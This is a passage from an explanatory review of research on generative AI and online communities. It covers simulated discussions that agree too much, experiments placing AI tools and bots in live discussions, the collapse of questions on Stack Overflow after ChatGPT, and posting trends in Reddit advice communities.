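Simulations that use newer models can still agree too much. *ThreadBench* (2026) compared real discussions with simulated ones, using models such as GPT-5.4 mini. Two existing simulators opened 20–44% of their comments by agreeing with somebody, depending on the subject, while real users did so in 6–9%. The researchers' own method did so in 5–8%, and its comments were close to real users' in length. The excess agreement therefore depends partly on how people build the simulation, and a better method can remove at least its most visible form. However,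 matching how often real users open with agreement doesn't show that simulated users disagree about the same things.

Findings on how models express emotion seem to conflict. In *Using LLMs to Mimic the Conversational Dynamics of Reddit Communities*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 1.0 Pro, already an old model, imitate users of r/science, a strictly moderated community. They conclude that the model understated joy and overstated anger. By contrast, GPT-4 Turbo wrote almost nothing violent about the 2016 election, and participants in the Collective Turing Test recognized AI partly by its lack of profanity and strong feeling.

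Jain and colleagues' own statistics seem to contradict their conclusion. They subtract the model's score from the real user's, so a negative difference means that the model's comments have more of the quality. The difference is negative for formality, which they correctly read as the model being too formal. By the same reading, the negative difference for joy and the positive one for anger mean that the model was too cheerful and not angry enough, which agrees with the other studies. The experiment also had no human judges and tested only one outdated model in one community, which is a narrow basis for any conclusion.

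Simulated commenters also resemble each other too much, as did replies from the simulator Wu and Khatua trained on synthetic responses. *One Model Is Not a Crowd* (2026) found that combining several models, and assigning each comment a topic, stance or emotion, made synthetic YouTube comments considerably more varied, but still less varied than people's. *Handle with CARE* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro to simulate how 207 Reddit communities reacted to particular posts. Telling the models which community they were imitating didn't reliably make the reactions more realistic.

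In *Social Simulacra in the Wild*, Goyal, Pal and colleagues (2026) compared participation on Moltbook, a site where AI agents post, with participation in five matching communities on Reddit. Posting was more unequal on Moltbook, with a Gini coefficient of 0.84 compared with 0.47 on Reddit. The coefficient is 0 if every account posts equally often and approaches 1 if a single account writes everything. About a third of Moltbook's authors posted in more than one of the communities, compared with 0.5% of Reddit's, so the Moltbook communities were to a large extent made up of the same agents.

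These differences matter most to anyone who uses a simulation instead of asking people. Suppose a software company wants to know what 100 users think of a planned change, and 22 of them oppose it. If a simulation produces two opponents, the company will mistake a serious split for near unanimity. Reading the comments won't reveal this, because each one may sound natural. A thousand simulated replies would have the same tendency to agree, so a larger simulation would only make the wrong estimate more precise.

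Advice gets worse in a similar way. In the invented thread about Larder, the software library that deleted Ines's data, the most useful comment was the objection that the clock setting does nothing on Windows. If Ines asked a chatbot to simulate the thread, she might get three friendly people who all recommend the clock setting. None of these recognition tests would count that as a failure, because they only test whether a comment's author can be identified, not whether the comment is true.

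### Adding AI to a live discussion

AI crowds out forum members only if it drives them away, which is a separate question from whether it can pass for one of them. The experiments closest to testing this add AI tools or AI comments to small live discussions and compare them with discussions that have none.

Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, recruited 680 people in the United States and divided them into groups of five. On a site built to resemble Reddit, each group had three ten-minute discussions: one about cats and dogs, one about the health benefits of oats, and one about universal basic income. Control groups had no AI. In the others, everybody had one of four tools that ran on GPT-4o:

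- a chat assistant beside the thread
- ready-made replies that agreed, disagreed or stayed neutral
- feedback on a draft comment
- ideas for starting a conversation

All four tools made comments longer. With the chat assistant, the average length rose from about 19 words to 29. The conversation ideas also spread participation more evenly within groups. None of the tools made people think better of each other's comments, and all increased the number of "dislike" reactions. People who had the chat assistant or the conversation ideas rated the discussion as less informative and lower in quality than the control groups did.

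The table shows three of the outcomes. The first two columns give differences from the control groups on a five-point scale, after adjusting for age, politics and other characteristics.

| Tool | Agreement that AI makes me more likely to take part | Rating of replies to my comments | Other members suspected of using AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (control) | – | – | 13.8% |
| Chat assistant | +0.38 | −0.18 | 38.9% |
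| Ready-made replies | +0.26 | +0.07 | 43.6% |
| Feedback on drafts | −0.15 | −0.09 | 39.1% |
| Conversation ideas | +0.02 | −0.29 | 37.7% |

Only the chat assistant's effect on willingness and the conversation ideas' effect on ratings are clearly distinguishable from chance in this analysis. The willingness question was whether AI suggestions would make people more likely to join online discussions, so it measures their opinion of the tool. Somebody could welcome help with their own comments and still leave a forum where everyone else uses the tool.

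Suspicion of AI use nearly tripled. *AI Rules?* (2024) cites earlier experiments in which people trusted each other less when they suspected AI use, so the increase could harm a forum even where the suspicion is wrong. However, the suspicious participants in this experiment had just received an AI tool and could reasonably guess that the others had one too, so their suspicion may have come as much from the instructions as from the comments. Members also wrote that other people's AI text was easy to spot and sounded generic or robotic.

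People wrote most of the comments at least partly themselves. Only 13–16% of those written with access to the chat assistant overlapped directly with its wording, since people used it largely to look things up or chat about the subject. The experiment is therefore better evidence about members who use AI than about bots. Møller and colleagues warn that AI can lower the quality of later conversation even among people who don't use it, but everybody in a group had the same tool, so the design doesn't cleanly separate the effect of reading AI-assisted comments from that of writing them.

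When a tool offered people ready-made replies, always including one that agreed and one that disagreed, they chose the agreeing reply 49% of the time and the disagreeing one 21% of the time. The extra agreement in AI-assisted discussions may therefore come partly from the users.

### A bot among the participants

In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025) tested a bot that posted its own comments. In two experiments in the United Kingdom, with 1,786 and 2,611 participants, groups of four or five discussed whether health care should use AI. After two, five and eight minutes, the bot posted an argument that nobody had yet mentioned, from a list based on a survey of 66 experts. It appeared as an ordinary participant in some groups and as a moderator in others, and in the second experiment some groups saw it labelled as AI.

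In the first experiment, groups with the bot raised an average of 16.2 different arguments, compared with 14.7 in groups without it. In the second, the averages were 16.2 to 17.4 with the bot and 15.4 without. These counts exclude the bot's own comments but include its arguments when members took them up. The bot supplied three arguments per discussion and the groups gained about one to two, so the whole gain could have come from members taking up the bot's arguments. That would still be useful in a discussion that had overlooked those arguments. Labelling the bot as AI made no clear difference.

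In the second experiment, people in groups with the bot felt they had slightly less opportunity to take part, by 0.12 to 0.20 standard deviations. The first experiment, which had no AI labels, showed no such difference. Participants in several of the bot conditions also felt that the discussion represented people's views less well.

Vuk and colleagues report that the bot didn't change how evenly people participated, but their measure couldn't have detected a change. They divided each person's number of comments by the group's average and compared these ratios between conditions. The ratios in any group average 1, whether everyone writes the same amount or one person writes nearly everything. Detecting a change would require measuring how far the ratios spread around 1. The ratios also don't show whether people wrote less in total, because dividing by the group's average removes that information.

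### How much of this tests crowding out

Møller and colleagues call their experiment one of the first direct tests of whether AI improves online discussions or fills them with low-quality interaction. Together with the two bot experiments, this controlled study of AI in live discussion provides some evidence that AI can make a discussion feel less worthwhile or less open to participants, which is an early step in crowding them out. None of the three controlled studies measured whether participants would have come back the next day.

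The settings also removed many of the usual reasons people stop contributing. Participants were paid to complete a short session, which Vuk and colleagues note may have kept everyone contributing, whereas forum volunteers are unpaid and can leave at any time. Ten minutes is too short for anybody to tire of correcting machine-written answers, and a group of five strangers has no regulars whose departure would make it worse. These features probably hide some crowding out of human contributions. The novelty of the tools could either hide more of it or exaggerate it.

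An experiment on Reddit itself did let people leave, but it tested awards rather than AI comments. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave small symbolic awards to relatively inexperienced users between April 2025 and January 2026. The awards came either from an account that looked human or from one that introduced itself as a bot. Each came with a short message that praised the user's logic, empathy or moral sense, or said they had won a lottery. The experiment had 2,442 observations, including a control group that got nothing.

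Users were more likely to write back to the apparent human. None of the awards increased how much people posted, and those who won the bot's lottery posted less over the next 12 hours than the control group. Praise from the bot had no such effect. For the lottery result on total length, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 0.9% of the time (p = 0.009). But the researchers compared eight kinds of award with the control group and didn't correct for this. The simplest correction, multiplying the p-value by eight, gives 0.072, above the usual threshold of 0.05. At most, the experiment suggests that an arbitrary message from a bot can make some new members post less for half a day.

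A direct test would add AI comments to randomly chosen threads or communities on a working forum, leave others alone, and follow the members for months. It would record who stopped posting, whether experienced answerers left first, and whether newcomers replaced them. The researchers would also have to ask the people who left whether they had started taking their questions to a chatbot, since that could also explain why they left. Such an experiment needs the members' consent, which the researchers behind the undisclosed AI accounts on r/changemyview did not seek. But members who have consented will be looking for AI in every thread, including those without it.

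## Stack Overflow before and after ChatGPT

Programmers posted about 207,000 questions on Stack Overflow in March 2014, its busiest month, and 969 in September 2026. Just over half of that fall came after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The number of questions had already been falling for years by then, so the total drop overstates how much people have replaced the forum with AI.

### What the counts include

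The table compares two sets of results from the Data Explorer, a web page where anyone can query a copy of Stack Exchange's database. PPC Land, a marketing news site, published the first set in August 2026. Cornelißen (2026) published the second in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*, using data up to 24 October.

| Month | Questions, as counted in early August 2026 | Questions, as counted on 24 October 2026 |
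| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2014 | 207,204 | 207,169 |
| November 2022 | – | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,938 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 3,314 | 4,166 |
| June 2026 | 1,076 | 1,705 |
| July 2026 | 1,442 | 1,175 |
| August 2026 | – | 1,019 |
| September 2026 | – | 969 |

October had 808 questions by the 24th, which put it on course for a little over 1,000.

Neither column includes deleted questions. Users and moderators keep deleting old posts, so the count for a past month normally shrinks. Simov Labs' *Data Intelligence Report* (2026), which used a copy of the data ending in 2022, has 209,224 questions for March 2014, about 2,000 more than survive today. Recent questions disappear much faster. The count for July 2026 was 1,442 in early August and 1,304 in Huxiu's *Stack Overflow快死了，新提问竟比内测时还少* (2026), published in mid-August. By late October, almost a fifth of the questions in the first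 count were gone. A programmer's blog post, *I Forgot About the Website I Used to Live On*, gives 1,346 from Stack Exchange's API, which also leaves out deleted questions.

Deletion probably also explains most of the disagreement over the number of questions in December 2025. Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall* gives 3,862, while another published figure is 6,866. *Stack Overflow’s forum is dead thanks to AI* (jpluimers, 2026) shows that the Data Explorer has a second table that keeps deleted posts, and the higher figure probably comes from there. A Hacker News post (2025) also seems to include deleted questions. It gives 5,025 for December before the month was over, and 5,346 for August 2008, of which only 3,744 survive. If people asked 6,866 questions in December 2025 and 3,862 survived the first few weeks, 44% had been deleted by then.

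Slashdot's *Stack Overflow Went From 200,000 Monthly Questions To Nearly Zero* gives the lowest published figure, about 300 questions a month. Slashdot posted it on 5 January 2026, so the figure almost certainly covers only the first days of that month. The total for all of January was about 2,900.

The table's counts for December 2025 and June 2026 rose by 26% and 58% between the August and October data. Deletion can't explain this, since it only lowers counts. Moderators may have restored some questions, or the database may now classify some other posts as questions. Small movements in these figures are unreliable. PPC Land reported that July's total was 34% above June's, the first sizeable rise since the previous September, but in the October data July is 31% below June.

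These problems are too small to explain the drop in questions. Even if moderators had deleted half of September's questions before the count, people would have asked only about 1,900 that month, compared with at least 109,120 in November 2022.

Question counts also don't measure readership. In ITPro's *If it would go away tomorrow, I wouldn't even notice it* (2026), Stack Overflow's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, said the site was "far from dead" and objected to people drawing that conclusion from a chart. The company's developer surveys suggest that reading has held up better than asking. In the 2023 survey, 42% of respondents visited the site daily. In the 2025 survey (Stack Overflow, 2025), about 25% visited daily or almost daily, and 68% rarely or never took part in questions and answers. The two groups of respondents may differ, but a fall from 42% to 25% is much smaller than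 the fall in questions.

### A slow decline, then a fast one

Between March 2014 and November 2022, monthly questions fell by 47%, or about 7% a year. Over the next three years and ten months, they fell by 99%, or about 71% a year.

The first decline was uneven. PPC Land's yearly totals stayed above two million from 2013 to 2017, fell to 1.76 million in 2019, rose to 1.86 million in 2020, when the pandemic sent people home, and fell to 1.34 million by 2022. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* dates the steady fall from June 2020, but that date partly reflects the unusually busy spring before it.

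If Stack Overflow had kept shrinking by about 15% a year, as it did from 2020 to 2022, it would still have had around 58,000 questions in September 2026. This projection can't prove what caused the rest of the fall, but any explanation has to account for why the decline sped up as well as for the decline itself.

After ChatGPT came out, the number of questions people asked on Stack Overflow each year fell by 41% in 2023, 49% in 2024 and 73% in 2025. People asked 108,981 questions in all of 2025, about as many as in the month ChatGPT was released.

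Strict moderation is the most popular rival explanation, and there is good evidence that it drove people away. Stack Overflow's founders wanted every question to be useful to readers ten years later. According to *I Forgot About the Website I Used to Live On*, moderators removed duplicates and weak questions more quickly from 2014. A beginner could have a question closed within minutes, with a link to an eight-year-old thread about a slightly different problem. In April 2018 Jay Hanlon, a vice-president of the company, wrote that too many people found the site "a hostile or elitist place". PPC Land cites research on 968 posts by new users, which found that 49% were closed, ignored or downvoted without explanation.

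Strict moderation alone cannot explain the collapse, because it was already years old in 2022, when people still asked 1.34 million questions. But it could have made the collapse faster. People who disliked the forum but had no alternative would have kept using it until ChatGPT gave them one. If so, the two causes multiplied each other's effects, and there is no single right way to divide the loss between them.

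People may also have run out of basic questions to ask, as the blogger jpluimers suggests. jpluimers adds that few new programming languages have become popular in the past decade and that many discussions have moved to GitHub, where programmers share code. The Pragmatic Engineer also mentions video and the chat service Discord. These factors could produce a slow decline, but they don't easily explain why it would suddenly speed up in December 2022. A shortage of basic questions could also explain the shift away from well-covered topics that Han and colleagues found, but they saw no similar shift when they repeated the analysis for 2019 to 2022.

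Coding assistants better explain why the decline kept accelerating. To use ChatGPT in early 2023, a programmer had to describe the problem and paste in the code, which is much of the work of writing a forum post. An assistant such as GitHub Copilot runs inside the code editor and can suggest a fix before the programmer has put a question into words. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that 44% of surveyed developers used AI tools in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025.

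The network effect could also have made the later losses larger, though, and monthly totals can't separate a better assistant from a worse forum.

### How much of the early fall ChatGPT caused

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated ChatGPT's effect on Stack Overflow in its first six months by comparing the site with the Russian, Chinese and mathematics forums described earlier. Weekly posts, counting both questions and answers, fell gradually from about 110,000 in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022, then to about 40,000 in the six months after the release. By their own figures, the later drop equals about three years of the earlier decline, which was about 7,000 weekly posts a year, although they write that it was more than five years' worth.

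The model uses the logarithm of the number of posts on each forum in each week, from January 2022 to May 2023:

log(posts) = forum effect + week effect + β × (1 for Stack Overflow after the release, otherwise 0)

The forum effect accounts for differences in size between forums, and the week effect accounts for anything that affected all of them at once, such as a holiday. β measures the extra change on Stack Overflow and was estimated at −0.163, an average fall of 15% over the six months. The estimated weekly loss grew as more people took up ChatGPT and levelled off at around 25% by the end of April 2023.

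The 25% fall covers all posts, though people often quote it as a fall in questions. For questions alone, the average effect was a 10% fall, and that estimate is much less certain. A rough 95% range for the average effect, calculated from the standard errors, runs from a fall of 24% to a fall of 5% for all posts, and from a fall of 20% to a rise of 1% for questions. Answers must have fallen by more than questions did, which is surprising if people simply asked a chatbot instead. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suggest that experienced members had less to gain from answering once fewer people were there to notice.

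Xue and colleagues found very similar figures, an average fall of 14.09% that grew to 27.88% by May 2023. Burtch and colleagues used a synthetic control, a weighted mix of comparison series chosen to match the forum's earlier trend. They found a fall of roughly 20% within 15 weeks, a result that Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues discuss.

The agreement is reassuring, although studies of the same forum over the same months can share the same faults. Critics have tested such estimates with placebo dates, on which nothing happened. Poleg warns in *Questions Humans Still Ask* that a strike by Stack Overflow's moderators and later changes in its policy on AI content also disturbed the series. This doesn't affect the estimate by Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, whose data ended just before the strike began in June 2023.

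In an analysis of 89,184 responses to Stack Overflow's 2023 survey, developers who used ChatGPT were 0.8 percentage points less likely to contribute every week than otherwise similar developers who didn't. The difference is small, and it doesn't show whether ChatGPT use or less frequent contribution came first. It probably understates the true gap, because people who had already left the forum were less likely to see its survey.

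The loss was larger for widely used programming languages, such as Python and JavaScript. Across 69 languages and related tools, those with more public projects on GitHub tended to lose more posts (a correlation of −0.45). ChatGPT was trained on more code in those languages and presumably answered questions about them better. A general loss of interest in the forum could explain the total decline but wouldn't obviously produce this pattern, so the pattern supports the explanation that people asked ChatGPT instead.

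None of these estimates covers the years when most of the remaining questions disappeared. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues chose not to extend theirs because good models had become available in Russia and China and had improved at mathematics, so the comparison forums could no longer be used to estimate what would have happened without AI. There is therefore a causal estimate of about 25% for the first six months of a decline that reached 99%. The case that AI caused most of the rest depends on timing and on the weakness of the other explanations.

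### Harder questions, and fewer of them

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues used votes to check whether people had taken only their worst questions to chatbots, in which case the forum might have lost little of value. They found that the share of badly rated questions hardly changed. Votes are a crude measure, and the researchers suggested testing whether the remaining questions had become more difficult.

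Han and colleagues sampled 30 Python questions a day from Stack Overflow, from two years before ChatGPT's release to three years after it, and had an AI system grade each of the 54,600 questions as basic, intermediate or advanced. Basic questions fell from an average of 33.5% before the release to 6.7% at the end of the period, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 53.8%. The code in the questions also became more complex, measured by the number of separate paths a program can take through it. Han and colleagues found similar shifts across 30 programming languages, with the largest in the most common ones.

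Stack Overflow's own account is similar. Replying to reports that the site was dead, the company's head of community wrote that 64% of respondents to the 2026 survey visited less often for simple questions, and that developers reported asking more advanced ones (quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow*, 2026).

These percentages are shares of a total that had fallen to almost nothing. The table below applies them to the whole forum's question counts for November 2022 and December 2025. The results are rough, since Python questions may have declined faster or slower than the rest, and the published shares don't add up to exactly 100%.

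| Difficulty | Share before | Share at the end | Questions, November 2022 | Questions, December 2025 | Fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | 33.5% | 6.7% | 36,600 | 280 | 99% |
| Intermediate | 53.3% | 35.1% | 58,200 | 1,460 | 97% |
| Advanced | 15% | 53.8% | 16,400 | 2,240 | 86% |

The share of questions that were advanced more than tripled, but their number still fell by about six-sevenths because the total number of questions fell to a twenty-sixth of its former size.

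Han and colleagues also conclude that the fall in easy questions happened almost entirely in data-rich topics, those with the most questions before ChatGPT. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because they treat common and rare topics as different on the grounds that the changes were statistically significant only for common tags (the subject labels that users attach). Among questions with the most common fifth of tags, the share of basic questions fell by an extra 0.13 percentage points a week after the release than before, compared with an extra 0.11 points among those with the rarest fifth. For intermediate questions, the figures were 0.14 and 0.09.

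But the rarest fifth of tags makes up only about 0.2% of all tag use, so the estimate of 0.11 is bound to be noisy and is not evidence that the true figure is zero. Chatbots may have taken easy questions away from obscure topics at much the same rate as from common ones. The finding that common topics as a whole lost share is better supported, since it holds for both user-chosen tags and topics assigned by software. *The Decline of Stack Overflow* reports a related pattern, in which arrays, the database language SQL and the Python library NumPy were among the subjects that fell most, while operating systems and app frameworks fell less.

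Losing basic questions on common topics probably does the least harm to the training of later models. A model trained on thousands of explanations of how to sort a list gains very little from another. The drop in advanced questions from 16,400 a month to 2,240 is more worrying, because those are more likely to involve faults that nobody has described before. Even if a higher proportion of the forum's questions are difficult than ever before, it may never receive one like Ines's about Larder.

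New technology does bring in some questions. The tag for OpenAI's programming interface went from 0.008% of questions before ChatGPT's release to 0.150% after it, a large enough increase that the number of such questions must have risen even though the forum's total fell. In 2023 Stack Overflow predicted that AI would bring more people into programming and that they would come to the forum with many new questions. Three years later, the forum gets fewer than 1% of the questions it got when ChatGPT came out.

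### Who stopped contributing

The studies differ on whether beginners or experts left first. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues grouped posts by how many times the author had posted before. Compared with the other forums, first posts fell by 8%, posts by people with 1 to 100 earlier posts fell by about 22%, and posts by people with more than 100 fell by 15%. Burtch and colleagues instead found a sharp drop among new users. The two teams used different comparison series, and Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues did not resolve the conflict.

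Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 contributors over 17 months and found that those with high reputations, the scores members earn from votes, withdrew at an accelerating rate. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) presents this as AI driving experts out. Huxiu argues that machine-written answers make it harder for experts to get recognition for their effort, which would be a form of crowding out. Experts may also have left because they come mainly to answer questions and there were fewer to answer. In that case, their departure follows from substitution and would have happened even if the forum had no machine-written posts.

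*Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, by Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), compares activity on the forum in the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release. The researchers labelled users "consumers" if at least 80% of their posts in the first year were questions, and "producers" if at least 80% were answers. Both labels required at least ten posts, which excluded about 95% of users. After the release, consumers asked less and answered more, while producers answered less and asked about as much as before.

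Some of this could have happened without ChatGPT. People chosen because they answered unusually little in one year will, on average, answer more in the next, and by the same effect the producers would answer less. Other results are harder to explain that way. The consumers' answers became more similar to GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions, and askers accepted a smaller share of them. The producers' answers, though fewer, did better than before. It seems that some regular askers began answering with a chatbot's help and didn't do it very well.

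### Where future experts would come from

Easy questions give beginners a reason to join the forum, even if they may be worthless as training data. SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026) describes how a newcomer usually asks something simple, comes back with a harder question, and months later answers somebody else's simple one. Chatbots interrupt this path because newcomers no longer need to ask, and members who are ready to start answering find hardly any questions at their level. By the rough figures above, the forum had about 280 basic questions in December 2025, or nine a day.

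When a forum attracts fewer newcomers and keeps a smaller share of them, the two losses multiply. Suppose that 1,000 people a month post for the first time, 10% of them are still active a year later, and a fifth of those become regular answerers. The forum gains 20 regular answerers from each month's newcomers. If the number of newcomers and the share who stay both halve, it gains only five.

Some evidence suggests that fewer newcomers stay. Du and colleagues at Beijing Normal University studied seven Stack Exchange communities. SmarterArticles reports that on the sites where AI answers best, the share of newcomers still active after a year fell by close to half after ChatGPT's launch, while the core of committed regulars barely changed. If recruitment was the problem, regulars would be expected to remain stable at first, because existing members can sustain a forum for years. Their stability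 is harder to reconcile with Ching's account of experts hurrying to leave, although Ching studied only Stack Overflow and the two teams defined experienced members differently.

The fall in retention doesn't prove that newcomers can no longer become experts through the forum. People with easy questions now ask a chatbot, so those who still come may be experienced programmers with one difficult problem, who would never have stayed long. Retention could then fall even if each type of newcomer were as likely to stay as before. Staying active for a year also doesn't make someone an expert, and barely enough time has passed since ChatGPT's release to see who would have become one. Programmers may learn just as much from chatbots and become excellent at their jobs, so the profession could have enough experts even if the forum didn't. The loop would still weaken if those programmers didn't share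 what they learned.

AI may offer another way into answering by helping people who mostly asked questions, the "consumers" in the study by Kim and colleagues, start contributing sooner. So far it doesn't look like a good replacement for the old way, because askers accept fewer of these users' answers and answering with AI may teach them little. They had also posted at least ten times in the year before ChatGPT, so they had joined the forum while beginners still had to ask their questions there.

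## Reddit and Wikipedia: where participation held up and where it fell

Unlike on Stack Overflow, posting in Reddit communities where people ask strangers for help held up after ChatGPT's release, at least compared with posting in Reddit's hobby communities. This is despite chatbots being able to answer many of the questions people ask there, about subjects such as tax, law, illness and broken computers. Wikipedia has lost readers, but the evidence that it has lost editors is much weaker.

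### Advice communities in ChatGPT's first six months

In *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) sorted 151 communities, before computing any results, by what kind of reply would satisfy a poster. In 26 informational communities, such as r/legaladvice and r/techsupport, people want a fact, a procedure or a diagnosis. In 29 support communities, such as r/GriefSupport, they want a response from another human. In six curiosity communities, such as r/explainlikeimfive, people ask questions for fun. The other 90, which served as the comparison group, are hobby communities such as r/knitting, where members mostly post projects, photos and chat.

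The researchers compared the number of posts from December 2022 to May 2023 with the number in the same months a year earlier, which removes seasonal swings. The period ends before the protests of June 2023, when many communities restricted posting because Reddit had raised the prices it charged outside software for access.

Posts in informational communities rose by an estimated 5.1% relative to the hobby communities. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 3.4% to a rise of 14%, so a large fall is unlikely, but the study doesn't establish that posting rose. No single community was responsible for the result, as the estimate stayed between about 3.6% and 7.4% when Ibrahim and Zaki left out each informational community in turn.

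If ChatGPT reduced posting across Reddit, and by as much in hobby communities as elsewhere, this comparison would not detect it. Ibrahim and Zaki chose hobby communities because chatbots seemed less likely to replace what people do there. Their list includes r/suggestmeabook, where people ask for recommendations that a chatbot can easily give, but a few communities like that among 90 would make little difference.

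### What placebo dates reveal

Ibrahim and Zaki tested the assumption of parallel trends by repeating their whole analysis at 66 placebo dates, using only data from before ChatGPT came out. ChatGPT can't have affected those results, so any apparent effect in them is drift, meaning that the groups were already growing apart.

| Communities | Change after ChatGPT's release | Average change at placebo dates | Range at placebo dates |
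| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Informational (26) | +5.1% | −0.4% | −12% to +10% |
| Support (29) | −1.8% | +11% | −17% to +27% |
| Curiosity (6) | −18.3% | −18% | −25% to −10% |

All changes are relative to the hobby communities.

Posts in the curiosity communities fell by 18.3%, but they had been falling at that rate for years, so the fall alone doesn't show that people switched to chatbots. Explaining things simply is what chatbots do best, and chance alone would produce so large a difference only about 0.2% of the time, but neither fact separates ChatGPT's effect from the earlier decline. Suppose that a curiosity community had 1,000 posts a month in spring 2020 and lost 18% a year while hobby communities held steady. It would have 820 in 2021, 672 in 2022 and 551 in 2023. A researcher would find an 18% fall between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT came out, and the same fall between 2020 and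 2021, before it existed.

A small p-value doesn't rule out this mistake, because it only means that the fall is unlikely to be random. Ibrahim and Zaki suggest that search engines may have been drawing these questions away from the communities for years by showing answers on the results page. ChatGPT could still have drawn away a few more, since the study covered only six communities and would probably have missed an extra loss smaller than about 9%.

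Placebo dates also help to judge the main result. The informational communities' average drift was reassuringly close to zero, but individual placebo estimates varied more than the published confidence interval would suggest. Using their standard deviation (0.062 in logarithms) as the margin of error raises the largest fall compatible with the data from 3.4% to about 7%. Ibrahim and Zaki don't do this because the placebo periods overlap. Even the looser limit would exclude most of the declines reported in earlier studies.

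### Whether AI posts hid a human decline

Steady totals could hide a loss if machine-written posts had replaced human ones. Ibrahim and Zaki calculated how many it would take to hide a fall of 8.3%, the smallest that earlier research had reported for Reddit. Such a fall would leave 91.7 human posts for every 100 before ChatGPT. The confidence interval allows a total as low as 96.6, so about 4.9 posts, or 5.1% of the total, would have to be synthetic. Informational communities would need this extra share beyond any rise in the hobby communities.

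They then ran the AI-text detector Fast-DetectGPT on 274,411 posts from 2021–22 and 2024–25. They compared how much the average score changed in each group rather than labelling individual posts as human or synthetic. This comparison cancels out any bias that stays the same over time.

To convert scores into shares of posts, they had four language models write posts to match 300 real ones. GPT-4o's posts scored an average of 2.48 points above the human posts, and those by GLM-5.2, the hardest model to detect, scored 1.56 points above. Scores in informational communities rose by 0.053 points relative to those in hobby communities. That rise would mean an extra 2.1% of posts were synthetic (0.053 / 2.48) if all synthetic posts were like GPT-4o's, or an extra 3.4% if they were like GLM-5.2's.

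Both figures are below 5.1%, but their confidence intervals reach 4.1% and 6.5%, so only the GPT-4o version clearly rules out a hidden fall of 8.3%. When Ibrahim and Zaki used only posts of at least 500 characters, the estimates were 3.5% to 5.6%. However, the detector samples come from 2024–25, when Reddit probably had far more synthetic text than in the six months covered by the main comparison.

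People could also have kept asking questions while AI took over answering them. Ibrahim and Zaki ran two detectors, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, on 223,775 comments, adding Binoculars because Fast-DetectGPT could barely recognise comments by most of the models. Neither detector showed synthetic comments building up faster in informational communities. But both would have missed replies written by DeepSeek-V3 or GLM-5.2. The test also only compares groups, and doesn't estimate the total share of AI text on Reddit.

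### The same communities in 2024 and 2025

ChatGPT was still early in its spread after six months, so a decline might have come later. Ibrahim and Zaki also compared posts from January 2021 through November 2022 with posts from January 2024 through November 2025. Posts in informational communities rose 24% relative to those in hobby communities, or about 13% after subtracting the drift found in the only placebo period of that length.

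They don't credit ChatGPT with the rise. Google signed a licensing deal with Reddit in February 2024 and began showing AI-written summaries to all American users that May, and either could have changed how many people reached Reddit. Some of the extra posts may also be synthetic. Even so, a 24% rise would have been hard to reach if posting had otherwise fallen sharply. If it had otherwise fallen by 8.3%, synthetic posts and visitors from search engines would together have had to add about a third to the number of posts. If it had fallen by 25%, they would have had to add about two-thirds.

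The study covers only English-language communities with at least about 100 posts a month, so it can't show whether small communities held up as well.

### Why earlier studies disagreed

*The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024) compared Stack Overflow with Reddit communities on the same programming topics. Posting fell on Stack Overflow, but the researchers detected no decline on Reddit. This agrees with the findings of Ibrahim and Zaki, whose informational group includes r/learnpython and r/learnprogramming.

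Gao and Hahn (2025), in *The Impact of ChatGPT on People's Engagement with Online Advice Communities*, studied advice forums on topics such as relationships, careers and health. Ibrahim and Zaki report the result as a fall of 0.227 posts per 10,000 members per day across 17 Reddit communities, which is 8.3% of the average. Posts per member would also drop by 8.3% if a community's membership grew by 9% and its number of posts stayed level, so some of the disagreement may come from the choice of measure.

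Ibrahim and Zaki raise a different objection. They say both teams used the same communities a year earlier as their comparison, which leaves long-running trends uncontrolled. This is only partly right for Burtch and colleagues, who compared the change in posting around 30 November 2022 with the change around the same date in 2021. A community that steadily loses 2% of its posts a month does so in both winters, so the trend cancels out. Their design is vulnerable to trends that speed up or slow down, and to anything that affected Reddit in only one of the two winters.

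The placebo results also matter for Stack Overflow, at least for the first six months after ChatGPT's release. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared Stack Overflow with other websites, so anything else that affected only Stack Overflow would look like an effect of ChatGPT. The midpoints of their "before" and "after" periods are about eight and a half months apart. Over that time, a drift as fast as the curiosity communities' would produce a fall of about 13%, close to the study's average estimate of 15%. This calculation doesn't show whether Stack Overflow was drifting that fast relative to the other sites, but repeating the analysis at earlier dates would.

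Drift of 18% a year can't explain the later fall in Stack Overflow's monthly questions, which was about 71% a year. Ibrahim and Zaki think the two platforms may really have responded differently, because Stack Overflow's stricter rules give people with a borderline question a reason to ask a chatbot instead.

### Google's summaries and Reddit comments

Google's AI Overviews are AI-written summaries that appear above ordinary search results and link to some of their sources. They could keep people away from Reddit by answering their questions, or lead people to discussions they would not otherwise have found. Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026), in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*, measured the net effect by using a Google rule that prevents the summaries from citing communities devoted to adult content, which ordinary search results still list.

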